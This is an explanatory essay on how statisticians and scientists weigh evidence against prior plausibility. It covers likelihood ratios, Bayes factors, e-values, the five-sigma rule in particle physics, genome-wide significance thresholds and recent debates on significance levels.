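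Researchers can also show the posterior under sceptical and optimistic priors side by side, as the reanalysis of the EOLIA trial did. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recommends this, on the principle that a conclusion comes from the data if it holds under the whole range of priors. In the ART trial, which tested a ventilation technique, the probability of harm was above 93% even with a prior that assumed a benefit.

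But the range has to include the priors that sceptics hold. The same guide describes the evidence from ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of treatment for septic shock, as decisive, because a p-value of 0.06 came with a 98% probability of benefit. With a flat prior, a p-value of 0.06 in any trial would give a 97% probability of benefit. The distribution from the Cochrane trials gives about 92%, which is encouraging but leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the treatment does no good.

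An analyst can plot the Bayes factor for a whole family of priors instead of picking a few. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 observations and a z-score of 1. Each prior has one peak on each side of zero, and the plot shows how the Bayes factor changes as the peaks move outwards. The Bayes factor in favour of the null is about 2.7 when the peaks are at 0.12 standard deviations, 20 when they are at 0.32 and 150 when they are at 0.5. The data therefore count strongly against medium-sized effects but hardly at all against tiny ones. Readers can look up the Bayes factor for the effect size they expected, but the plot covers only one family of priors.

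Robert Matthews and Leonhard Held have developed a method for working backwards from a significant result. The analyst calculates how sceptical a reader would have to be to remain unconvinced, and readers can then decide whether that much scepticism is reasonable.

Suppose a trial of 300 patients finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg, with a standard error of 2. The z-score is 3, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 9.9. The sceptic has a bell-curve prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of k standard errors. Combining this prior with the data multiplies the estimate by f = k²/(k² + 1) and the standard error by √f. The sceptic's 95% posterior interval just touches zero when f × z = 1.96 × √f, which gives:

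k = 1.96 / √(z² − 1.96²)

For a z-score of 3, k is 0.86, so the prior has a standard deviation of about 1.7 mmHg. Before the trial, this sceptic is 95% sure that the effect is within 3.4 mmHg of zero. Afterwards, their estimate is 2.6 mmHg, with an interval from 0 to 5.1. Their prior has the same weight as an earlier trial of about 400 patients that found no effect.

The table repeats the calculation for other results from a trial of the same size:

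| Estimated fall in blood pressure (mmHg) | Z-score | Sceptic was 95% sure the effect was within | Size of imaginary earlier trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2.1 | 10.2 mmHg of zero | 44 patients |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 mmHg of zero | 188 patients |
| 6 | 3 | 3.4 mmHg of zero | 403 patients |
| 8 | 4 | 2.2 mmHg of zero | 949 patients |

The result in the first row is significant, with a p-value of 0.036, but very mild scepticism is enough to undermine it. Even a reader who thought the drug might lower blood pressure by 10 mmHg would end up with an interval that includes zero. Only a reader who had already almost ruled out an effect of more than 2.2 mmHg would doubt the result in the last row. That belief would be hard to defend if similar drugs usually lower blood pressure by 5 to 10 mmHg.

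This calculation assumes that the sceptic doubts large effects but doesn't put a lump of prior probability on an effect of exactly zero. Colquhoun's reverse calculation includes such a lump, which can make a large difference. With a z-score of 3 and a bell-curve prior centred on zero for the size of any real effect, the Bayes factor against the null can't exceed about 18. A reader who was 95% sure that the drug did nothing at all would still give that hypothesis a probability of at least 51%.

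## Can evidence be measured without any prior?

Since every source of priors leaves room for dispute, some statisticians have tried to measure evidence without one. The statistician Richard Royall distinguished three questions: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the data as evidence. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) illustrates them with a patient, Eve, who tests positive for a skin disease. The test detects 95% of cases but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. A positive result is therefore 19 times as probable if Eve has the disease as if she doesn't, and for Royall this ratio fully answers the question about evidence. To decide what to believe, her doctor also needs a prior, because a rare disease can still be improbable after a positive test, as in Howson's example. To decide whether to treat her, the doctor must also weigh the benefits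 and harms of treatment.

Royall's measure rests on the law of likelihood. By this law, data support hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they are more probable under A than under B, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. Likelihoodists, who measure evidence this way, often count a ratio of 8 or more as strong evidence, though they admit the cutoff is arbitrary. If a tea taster judges three pairs in a row correctly, the ratio is 8 in favour of infallibility over guessing.

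### How often a likelihood ratio misleads

A likelihood ratio can favour a false hypothesis over a true one, but it rarely does so strongly. If both hypotheses are simple, meaning that each gives every result a definite probability, the chance that the ratio favours the false one by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. The same bound applies to Bayes factors against a true point null.

The chance of a misleading ratio of 8 is at most 12.5%, and it is usually much lower. Suppose a guesser takes the ten-pair test and the rival hypothesis is a hit rate of 0.75. The ratio in favour of 0.75 reaches 8 only if the guesser gets nine or ten pairs right, which happens 1.1% of the time. For the mean of a fixed number of normal measurements, the chance is never above about 2%, however far apart the two hypotheses are. But some tests do reach the 12.5% limit. A guesser has a 1/8 chance of getting three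 pairs right in a row, which gives a ratio of 8 in favour of infallibility.

### The need for a rival

Royall thought that data can't be evidence for or against a single hypothesis. Tokhadze gives an example that might support this view. Two people share a gene variant that one person in 10,000 carries. The chance of this is about 1 in 20,000 if they are siblings and 1 in 100 million if they are unrelated. The data favour the sibling hypothesis by a factor of 5,000, even though they are very improbable under it.

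This is a good reason not to treat improbable data as evidence against a hypothesis when nobody has checked the alternatives. But sometimes nobody has an alternative to check. When the taster gets the first ten pairs right and only five of the next ten, a likelihoodist can't criticise the assumption of a constant hit rate until someone suggests a specific rival hypothesis, such as that the taster got tired.

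Many rival hypotheses are also too vague to have a likelihood. "The taster has some ability" covers every hit rate above 1/2, and each rate gives the data a different probability. If a taster gets 60 of 100 pairs right, the best-fitting hit rate, 0.6, has a likelihood ratio of 7.5 over guessing. Averaging the ratio over all rates from 0.5 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives only 1.8, but that average requires a prior. A review of the philosopher Elliott Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists this as a limitation of likelihoodism.

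A likelihoodist can avoid averaging by publishing the likelihood of every hit rate. In this example, every rate between 0.50 and 0.69 has at least an eighth of the highest likelihood, so the data don't strongly favour any other rate over these. This summary is useful, but it doesn't combine the evidence for or against ability into one number.

### Hypotheses made to fit the data

Royall discussed a shuffled deck whose top card turns out to be the ace of diamonds. This result has a probability of 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. The likelihood ratio is therefore 52 in favour of the trick deck. Any other card would have equally favoured a trick deck made up entirely of that card. The 1/k bound on the probability of a misleading likelihood ratio of k or more doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a rival hypothesis chosen before the card is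 turned.

Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for that particular trick deck over a normal one. He said people who still believe the deck is normal gave the trick deck a low prior. Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, objects that this leaves the criticism to the researcher, who may be strongly attached to the hypothesis. She also points out that a hypothesis made to fit the data may be quite plausible. Suppose a trial finds no overall effect, and the researchers then search for a subgroup in which the drug seems to work. The likelihood ratio for that subgroup, and the prior for an effect in it, are the same as if they had chosen the subgroup beforehand.

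A Bayesian can explain why drawing an ace of diamonds is no evidence of a trick deck. Suppose the prior probability of a trick deck is 1 in 1,000, spread equally over the 52 possible trick decks. After the draw, the probability of a trick deck is still 1 in 1,000, but all of it now falls on the ace-of-diamonds version. Royall can't give this explanation without adopting a prior. The subgroup example is harder for everyone, because readers who see only the best result can't allow for the search unless the researchers report it.

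Michael Lew, commenting on Mayo's post, answered that likelihoods can be compared only within one statistical model. A model in which the taster has a constant hit rate doesn't include the hypothesis that the taster was bound to give this exact sequence of answers. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) also rejects the claim that the likelihood principle leads to such hypotheses. Gandenberger asked Lew what would stop someone from enlarging the model to include both kinds of hypothesis. Lew replied that a model large enough to include the "sure thing" hypothesis would contain nothing to compare it with.

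Lew's restriction greatly reduces the problem in simple models. If a guesser answers 100 pairs, some hit rate other than 1/2 will fit better than 1/2 in 92% of tests, but the best-fitting rate will have an advantage of 8 or more in only 3.5% of them. The restriction helps less when the model is flexible, and a likelihoodist needs some other reason for choosing one model over another.

### Can likelihoods guide belief?

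Gandenberger, whose proof of the likelihood principle appeared earlier, doesn't think likelihoods are enough for science. In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications for the Philosophy*, Gandenberger (2015) wants a method that respects the evidence, guides belief or action, and uses only inputs that have a basis in evidence. He thinks frequentist methods misrepresent the evidence, likelihoodist methods give no guidance, and Bayesian methods rely on priors without a sufficient basis. In *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, Gandenberger (2014) argues that no rule based on likelihoods alone can provide that guidance.

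A rule that uses no prior might tell us to believe A over B whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Tokhadze illustrates the difficulty with the example of a machine that can select any combination of ten numbered tickets. On its first run it selects 0, 4, 6 and 8. That selection has a probability of 1/1024 if the machine selects at random, and 1 if it is set to select those four every time. The likelihood ratio of 1,024 favours the second hypothesis, but a hypothesis of that kind would have fitted any other selection equally well. With enough tickets, the ratio would exceed any threshold.

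Tokhadze replies that the threshold can vary with the problem. Here it could be above 1,024 but below 2^20 (about a million), so that we would believe the fixed rule if the machine selected the same tickets twice. But someone who requires a ratio above 2,000 behaves exactly like a Bayesian with prior odds of 1 to 2,000, so this reply seems to reintroduce the prior.

Tokhadze argues more convincingly that comparing two theories requires only the ratio of their prior probabilities. Scientists may judge two theories about equally plausible without knowing the probability of either, for example because they can't list all the other possible theories. A likelihood ratio of 10 then makes one theory ten times as probable as the other. Tokhadze accepts that people sometimes can't agree even on the ratio of priors, as in arguments about whether God designed the constants of physics.

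Sober would use Bayesian methods where evidence supports the prior, as when the rate of a disease is known. Otherwise, he says, "you should change the subject" from belief to evidence. This is reasonable advice for someone writing up an experiment, whose readers can add their own priors, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether to rely on a theory. Gandenberger favours wider use of Bayesian methods despite the difficulty of choosing priors.

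### Betting against the null

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a measure of evidence that needs neither a prior nor a rival hypothesis that anyone believes. A researcher starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the null were true. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a large profit is evidence against the null.

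In the tea test, the researcher could start with $1 and bet all their money on each pair. A right answer multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.5. If the taster is guessing, both answers are equally likely and the multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. After nine right answers and one wrong, the researcher has 1.5⁹ × 0.5, or $19.22.

That final sum is an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every possibility the null covers. It is also an e-value for the broader null that the hit rate is at most 1/2. If the hit rate is P, each pair multiplies the money by 0.5 + P on average, which is at most 1 when P is at most 1/2.

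The $19.22 equals the likelihood ratio for a hit rate of 0.75 over guessing, and any likelihood ratio against a simple null is an e-value. Let p(x) be the probability of result x under the null and q(x) its probability under an alternative chosen beforehand. The expected value of the ratio under the null is then

Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] = Σ q(x) = 1

The error guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. Suppose that under the null an e-value has probability c of reaching 20. These cases contribute at least 20c to its expected value, which can't exceed 1, so c is at most 1/20. In general, the probability under the null of an e-value of 1/α or more is at most α. An experimenter who rejects the null when the e-value reaches 20 will therefore do so wrongly in at most 5% of tests.

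This guarantee can make real ability harder to detect. With ten pairs, the bet above reaches $20 only after a perfect score. The false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and a taster with a hit rate of 0.75 passes 5.6% of the time, compared with 24% under the ordinary rule of nine or more right answers. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, but for nine right answers that p-value is 0.052 instead of the usual 0.011.

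Researchers can also bet without describing how the data would behave if the null were false. Suppose a school claims that its average mark is 50 out of 100. A sceptic could bet on randomly chosen pupils one at a time, gaining 1% of their current money for each point a pupil scores above 50 and losing 1% for each point below. If the claim is true, the average change from each bet is zero, whatever the distribution of marks. Marks of 80, 70, 90 and 60 would turn $1 into $2.40.

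Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing whether bits are random by compressing them with a program such as zip. If 1,000 bits shrink to 990, the e-value against randomness is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The program implies an alternative distribution for the bits, but nobody has to believe this distribution produced them.

The game also prevents the trick with Royall's deck, because the researcher must bet before seeing the card. A dollar bet on the ace of diamonds at fair odds becomes $52 with probability 1/52 and is otherwise lost. A dollar spread equally over all the cards always returns $1.

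### Stopping the game at any time

A single e-value's guarantee holds only for the sample it was designed for. Suppose a researcher bets a new dollar on every pair, receiving $2 if the taster is right and nothing otherwise. Each payoff is an e-value. But if the researcher stops after the first right answer and reports only the last bet, the reported payoff will always be $2, even if the taster is guessing.

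An e-process is a series of values, updated as data arrive, whose expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the experiment stops, provided the decision to stop uses only the data so far. The running total from a series of fair bets is an e-process if all the money is reinvested after each bet, because earlier losses stay in the total. A theorem of the French mathematician Jean Ville implies that an e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 under the null, however long the experiment runs.

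Researchers can also combine studies by multiplying their e-values. Chugg and colleagues imagine that a trial of 50 patients gives a p-value of 0.1, which encourages a manager to pay for 30 more patients. The standard ways of combining p-values don't allow for a second study that depends on the first. If the two batches had e-values of 4 and 6, their product of 24 would be valid, provided the researchers fixed the second bet before seeing the second batch.

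### The comparison on 21 criteria

Chugg and colleagues collected 21 criteria for a measure of evidence from the frequentist, Bayesian and likelihoodist traditions. This table shows eight of them. The likelihood ratios compare two simple hypotheses, the Bayes factors use the analyst's own prior, and the e-value columns include e-processes.

| Criterion | P-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor | All e-values | Some e-values |
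|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on the analyst | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Can count against one hypothesis without a rival | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handles hypotheses that cover many values | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits false alarms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the same meaning in any sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Favours the true hypothesis as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
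| Combines studies when early results affect later plans | No | Yes | Yes, without error rates | Yes | Yes |
| Allows any reason for stopping within a study | No | Yes | Yes, without error rates | No | Yes |

The "No" for Bayes factors and false alarms applies to null hypotheses that cover many values. With a point null, a Bayes factor is an e-value, so it has the same guarantee. With a broader null, it usually has the guarantee only on average over the analyst's prior within the null. Under mild conditions, for any given prior on the alternative, exactly one prior within the null makes the Bayes factor an e-value.

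Chugg and colleagues warn against using the list as a scorecard. The last column is especially generous because different e-values can satisfy different criteria, and none satisfies all 21. P-values would also do better with a "some" column, because a p-value calculated from an e-process lets researchers stop for any reason. The first e-value column is the fairer comparison, and it still supports the claim that e-values both limit false alarms and let researchers extend a promising line of studies.

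### Is the bet a prior?

The researcher has to choose the bet, and the choice can matter a lot. Each bet in this table matches a different hit rate, and the last three columns show what $1 becomes.

| Hit rate the bet matches | Multiplier if right / wrong | 7 right of 10 | 9 right of 10 | 10 right of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 / 0.8 | $1.83 | $4.13 | $6.19 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 / 0.5 | $2.14 | $19.22 | $57.67 |
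| 0.9 | 1.8 / 0.2 | $0.49 | $39.67 | $357 |
| 1 | 2 / 0 | $0 | $0 | $1,024 |

The bottom row also shows why a small e-value need not support the null. One mistake loses all the money, even though nine right answers out of ten do not suggest guessing. A researcher who bets nothing will always keep exactly $1, no matter how false the null is. Chugg and colleagues say that a small e-value supports the null only if its reciprocal is an e-value against the alternative and someone could seriously hold that alternative.

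Dividing the dollar between bets has the same effect as a prior on the size of the taster's ability. Putting half on the bet for a hit rate of 0.6 and half on the bet for 0.9 gives $21.90 after nine right answers, which is exactly the Bayes factor for a prior that gives each hit rate a 50% chance. As a measure of evidence, the e-value therefore depends on the same sort of choice that divided Bem and his critics.

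But the false-alarm guarantee holds for any fair bet, and a bad choice only makes the test slower or less powerful. If the true hit rate is 0.75, the bet designed for that rate typically takes about 23 pairs to reach $20. The bet designed for 0.6 takes about 37 pairs, and the bet for 0.9 takes about 78.

The researcher can also adjust each bet using earlier answers, for example by following the flat-prior prediction described earlier, (r + 1)/(n + 2). Nine right answers and one wrong, in any order, then give $9.31, which is the Bayes factor for that prior. This researcher has learned from the data without claiming to hold a prior, but has made the same bets as someone who holds the flat prior.

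No bet includes a prior probability for the null itself. The all-or-nothing bet in the bottom row would win $1,024 on the drunk friend's ten coin tosses, the same as on the taster's ten pairs, so the e-value gives no reason to believe either person more than the other.

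## How do working sciences allow for prior plausibility?

Scientists in many fields report p-values without stating a prior, but they still ask for more evidence for some claims than for others, often by lowering the significance level. A psychologist usually needs a p-value below 0.05, while a geneticist searching the whole genome needs one below 0.00000005. A stricter level can have the same effect as a lower prior, but it can also serve other purposes, and readers often can't tell why the scientists chose it.

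### The five-sigma rule

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if the z-score is at least 5, which they call five sigma. They use one-sided p-values, so the p-value must be at most 1 in 3.5 million. In *Five sigma revisited*, the physicist Louis Lyons (2023) compares this to calling 22 coin tosses correctly.

One reason for the rule is that physicists look in many places. Cousins traces it to the 1960s, when they searched for new particles by checking large numbers of graphs for bumps. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes an estimate that chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps and hundreds of three-sigma bumps every year. Searching about 150,000 places a year would produce roughly those numbers, but only one five-sigma bump every 23 years. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld therefore advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects".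 According to Physics World, five sigma became the general benchmark after two teams announced the top quark in 1995.

Physicists can also correct directly for the number of places they searched. A local p-value is the chance of such a large bump at the place where it appeared, and a global p-value is the chance of one anywhere in the search. If a search covers 100 independent places, a local result of five sigma is about four sigma globally. But physicists have to decide what counts as "anywhere". Lyons points out that it might mean one analysis to a graduate student and every analysis of CERN's data to the head of the laboratory.

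Another reason is that physicists may underestimate the errors in their equipment. If these errors dominate and are twice as large as the physicists think, a five-sigma result is only 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is about 20,000 times as large. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) passes on Cousins's suggestion that physicists with a result above five sigma calculate how much larger the errors would have to be to bring it down to five sigma, then ask whether errors of that size are plausible.

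The last reason is prior plausibility, which Lyons calls the "subconscious Bayes' factor". For example, physicists are so confident that energy is conserved that they would want extremely strong evidence before accepting that it is not. They rarely write this confidence down as a number.

Five sigma is far more than physicists need to rule out luck when they search in a single place. According to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013), luck stops being a serious explanation nearer three sigma, once the analysis allows for the number of places searched. The rest of the margin guards against faults and implausible claims, but the five-sigma rule doesn't specify how much is for each.

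### The Higgs boson and the faster-than-light neutrinos

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled 730 km from CERN and arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. With uncertainties of 6.9 nanoseconds from chance and 7.4 from the equipment, the result had a z-score of 6. Most physicists doubted it, and the OPERA team asked others to look for a mistake. In early 2012 the team found a loose optical cable and a clock that ran at the wrong speed. After they corrected these faults, the neutrinos no longer appeared to travel faster than light.

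On 4 July 2012 two teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle that resembled the Higgs boson. Each had a result of about five sigma, weaker than OPERA's, but physicists accepted the discovery almost at once. The physicist Tommaso Dorigo wrote on the website Science 2.0 that the vast majority of particle physicists were already certain after the three-sigma results of the previous winter.

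Prior evidence explains much of the difference. The Standard Model, which had passed many other tests, predicted the Higgs boson. Relativity, which was also well tested, counted against OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light, although they had much lower energies than OPERA's neutrinos.

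The Higgs result also came from two separate detectors. Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that could produce its result, and faster-than-light neutrinos have a prior probability of one in a million. After OPERA's announcement, a fault is 10,000 times as probable as a faster-than-light neutrino. For the Higgs, both detectors would need a fault, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 if the faults are independent. Someone who began with even odds that the particle existed should think it 10,000 times as probable as a pair of faults, even before considering that both bumps appeared at nearly the same mass.

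Raising the threshold would not have solved OPERA's problem. Unlimited data would have removed the uncertainty from chance, leaving only the 7.4 nanoseconds from the equipment. The z-score would have risen to 8.2, but the loose cable would still have distorted the measurement. In 2022 the CDF experiment similarly reported a mass for the W boson that was seven sigma from the Standard Model's prediction. Later measurements by ATLAS and, in 2024, by CMS disagreed with CDF's.

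### O'Hagan's question to the physicists

Prompted by a question from Lindley, O'Hagan first criticised the five-sigma standard in a message to a Bayesian mailing list six days after the Higgs announcement. He also asked whether anyone had told physicists "what bad science" frequentist analysis was. O'Hagan's *Higgs Boson* summarises the more than thirty substantial replies he received.

O'Hagan had assumed that a false announcement would not be a disaster, but some physicists disagreed. The search had taken about 45 years and billions of dollars, and the field could lose its credibility and funding if the announcement was wrong. Others mentioned the many masses they had searched and the many three-sigma results that had vanished. One pointed out that even five sigma had not always been enough, because a team had retracted a 5.6-sigma claim to have found a pentaquark, a particle made of five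 quarks.

In his reply, which appears in *More on statistical reasoning and Higgs* (2012), Lyons called the rule an "unfortunate tradition" that journal editors liked more than physicists did, and said physicists would rather just report the p-values. He added that they weren't opposed to Bayesian methods, but when comparing a smooth curve with a smooth curve plus a bump, they didn't know what prior to use for the bump's unknown properties and would welcome advice.

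O'Hagan concluded that five sigma was a "fudge". He thought physicists would happily announce a particle if they could show rigorously that they were 99.99% certain of it. Because they couldn't quantify unknown faults, they required an "absurdly high level of significance" from the part of the analysis they could calculate. He admitted that a full Bayesian analysis would be very demanding, and that quantifying everything that could go wrong would be the hardest part.

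The five-sigma level is more reasonable than it looks, even for a Bayesian who starts with 50:50 odds. At five sigma, the Bayes factor for a particle over chance is at most about 270,000. If the particle could equally well have had any of 100 distinguishable masses, averaging over them lowers the maximum to about 2,700. The probability of the particle is then at most 99.96%, slightly less than O'Hagan's figure, before any allowance for faults. Searching many places therefore weakens the evidence for a Bayesian too, because the prior has to be spread over all of them.

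Fowlie (2019), in *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches*, found a similar drop in significance in a simplified version of the ATLAS search. Correcting for the range of masses lowered it by about one sigma. The significance calculated from the posterior probability of "no particle" was usually lower by another one or two sigma, depending on the prior and the amount of data. Fowlie had earlier analysed a bump that ATLAS and CMS saw at 750 GeV in 2015. The global p-value in the ATLAS data was about 0.02, but with even prior odds the probability of no new particle was still about 20%. The bump disappeared when more data came in.

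### Different thresholds for different searches

In 2013 Lyons suggested replacing the single rule with a graded set of thresholds. He meant the numbers to start a discussion, not to be binding. The table shows six of these thresholds and adds, in the last column, the largest possible Bayes factor against luck at each one, before any correction for the number of places searched.

| Search | How surprising a discovery would be | Places to look | Suggested threshold | Largest Bayes factor against luck |
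|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | Not surprising | One | 3 sigma | 90 |
| Unexpected magnetism of the muon | Surprising | One | 4 sigma | 3,000 |
| Higgs boson | Moderately surprising | A range of masses | 5 sigma | 270,000 |
| Supersymmetric particles | Surprising | Very many | 7 sigma | 4 × 10^10 |
| Gravitational waves | Not surprising | Enormously many | 7 sigma | 4 × 10^10 |
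| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously surprising | One | Over 8 sigma | Over 8 × 10^13 |

Lyons's thresholds partly work as priors. Eight sigma requires about 300 million times as much evidence against chance as five sigma. That would suit someone who thinks faster-than-light neutrinos are that much less plausible than the Higgs boson and who is concerned only about chance results. But a higher threshold doesn't guard against other errors, and with enough data OPERA's result could have passed eight sigma too.

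The table also combines different reasons in one number. Gravitational waves and supersymmetric particles both have a threshold of seven sigma, although physicists expected the waves and would have been surprised by the particles, so a reader can't work out the prior from the threshold alone. When physicists announced the first detection of a gravitational wave in 2016, they reported a significance of at least 5.1 sigma, after allowing for the search. Few people objected that this was less than seven, because two distant detectors had recorded the same signal and its shape matched the theory.

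A fixed threshold also ignores what the alternative predicts. Lyons imagines an experiment that should record 1 event if there is no new particle and 10 if there is one. It records 10, a 5.2 sigma result that strongly favours the particle. If the experiment runs for ten times as long, it should record 10 events without the particle or 100 with it. If it records 31, the result is still 5.3 sigma, but the data are about 100 million times more probable if there is no particle than if there is one. The prior is not the problem here, because no reasonable prior could make 31 events good evidence for a theory that predicts 100.

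In *Higgs Discovery and the Look Elsewhere Effect*, the philosopher Richard Dawid also criticises the rigid rule for ignoring the details of each search. He connects this criticism to the question of how far theoretical reasoning should affect the significance of data. By 2023 Lyons wanted physicists to report the p-values, the likely equipment errors, the number of places searched and the degree of surprise. He suggested that a group of respected physicists might then decide what counts as a discovery. His proposal would make the reasons visible, but the group would still have to use judgement to weigh them.

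### The genome-wide threshold

Geneticists look for variants, small differences in DNA, that are more common in people with a disease. They usually require a p-value below 5 × 10^-8, or about 5.5 sigma in a two-sided test. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told Plus magazine that geneticists set such a strict threshold because, like the physicists at CERN, they look in a huge number of places.

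The usual justification for the threshold is the number of tests. People of European ancestry have roughly a million common variants that vary independently. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 5 × 10^-8, and using that as the threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search below 5%. Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas proposed this threshold in 1996, before such searches were practical. Populations in Africa have more independent variants, so the same calculation gives a stricter threshold for them.

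The other justification uses prior odds. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a group that searched for variants linked to seven common diseases, supposed that about ten of a million independent regions of the genome contained a detectable link. The prior odds for any one region are then 1 to 100,000. With a power of 0.5, the screening calculation gives these results:

| Significance level | Odds that a significant result is real |
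|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 5 × 10^-7 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 × 10^-8 | 100 to 1 |

The consortium chose a p-value threshold of 5 × 10^-7. It noted that this argument depends only on the prior odds and the power, not on the number of tests.

The two justifications give similar thresholds for a search of the whole genome but different ones for a study of a single variant. Correcting for the number of tests would allow a threshold of 0.05, because there is only one test. The prior-odds argument still requires a p-value of about 10^-7, unless there is good reason to think the variant more promising than the rest.

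The history of genetics supports the prior-odds argument. Before they could search the whole genome, researchers tested "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant, often at the 0.05 level. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression in samples of up to about 440,000 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. The earlier researchers had acted as if their candidates had fairly high priors, but they hadn't had to state or defend those priors.

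Geneticists can also build plausibility into the thresholds without giving up control of false alarms. In 2006 Christopher Genovese and colleagues showed that researchers can give each hypothesis its own weight, as long as they fix the weights beforehand and the weights average 1. Suppose 10,000 of the million variants are in genes already linked to a disease. A geneticist could use a threshold of 2.5 × 10^-6 for these and 2.5 × 10^-8 for the other 990,000. If the judgement about plausibility is wrong, the geneticist loses some power, but the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% either way.

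### The proposal to use 0.005

In *Redefine statistical significance* (2018), the economist Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues, including James Berger, Ioannidis and Wagenmakers, proposed lowering the usual threshold for claims of new effects from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". They argued that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. They also used the prediction markets and Johnson and colleagues' reanalysis to argue that the prior odds of a real effect in psychology may be only about 1 to 10.

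This table gives the share of significant results that are false alarms, with a power of 0.8:

| Prior odds of a real effect | Level of 0.05 | Level of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1 to 10 | 38% | 6% |
| 1 to 100 | 86% | 38% |

Lowering the significance level by a factor of ten exactly makes up for prior odds that are ten times lower. In this limited sense, a threshold can substitute for a prior, but a single threshold does so for only one value of the prior odds. A threshold of 0.005 is stricter than necessary for likely hypotheses, while more than a third of significant results about very unlikely ones are still false.

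Keeping the power at 80% with the stricter level requires about 70% more participants. If researchers don't recruit them, the power falls to about 50%. Benjamin and colleagues thought the larger samples were worthwhile because researchers would waste less effort following up false positives.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens and 87 colleagues replied the same year in *Justify Your Alpha* (alpha is another name for the significance level). They doubted that the 0.05 threshold was a leading cause of failed replications and feared that larger studies would leave less money for replicating earlier work. They recommended that researchers choose a level for each study and justify it before collecting the data.

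Lakens and colleagues' proposal that researchers justify their own significance thresholds fits Neyman and Pearson's view that the investigator should balance the two kinds of error. It also lets researchers account for prior plausibility. A researcher who wants at most 6% of significant results to be false could use a threshold of 0.05 for a hypothesis with even odds and 0.0005 for one with odds of 1 to 100. But the researcher has to state the odds, and will often have a motive to exaggerate them. A common threshold is cruder, but researchers can't adjust it to suit themselves. The proposal therefore depends on reviewers who are willing to reject a poor justification, preferably before anyone knows the results.

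### What statisticians' organisations recommend

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published a statement with six principles about p-values. One is that a p-value doesn't measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. Another is that scientists shouldn't base a conclusion only on whether the p-value passes a threshold. The ASA mentioned Bayesian methods among several that could supplement or replace p-values, but it didn't tell researchers to use priors.

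Three years later, an editorial in one of the ASA's journals urged researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". More than 800 scientists signed a similar appeal in *Nature*. In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2019), Blakeley McShane, Gelman, Robert and two colleagues proposed treating the p-value as one consideration among several, including earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism and the quality of the data. They saw no reason to put the p-value first and count the others only if it is small enough.

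Ioannidis disagreed, although he had supported the 0.005 proposal. He thought that researchers could more easily turn biased results into claims in fields without fixed rules. The ASA's president appointed a task force, partly because many people had mistaken the editorial for official policy. In 2021 the task force concluded that p-values and significance tests make conclusions more rigorous when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

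McShane and colleagues are right that plausibility should affect how we interpret a result. But if an author only lists it as a consideration, readers can't tell how much weight it was given. Two reviewers could reject the same paper, one because its claim seemed implausible and the other because its data seemed poor, and the author couldn't answer either without knowing which objection mattered more. A stated prior would show how large the disagreement was, as it did for the EOLIA trial.

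### Bayesian trials at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In most trials, it expects a one-sided test to have at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains when a company could base its main conclusion on a posterior probability instead. It is nonbinding draft guidance, issued for public comment in January 2026. When announcing it, the FDA said that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study.

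A company would have to specify its prior before the trial and justify it. It should search for all the relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug, and show that it didn't pick only the favourable studies. If similar drugs have failed, the company could use a sceptical prior, though the FDA notes that this has not been standard practice. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) stresses that the FDA permits Bayesian methods but asks companies to justify them in detail.

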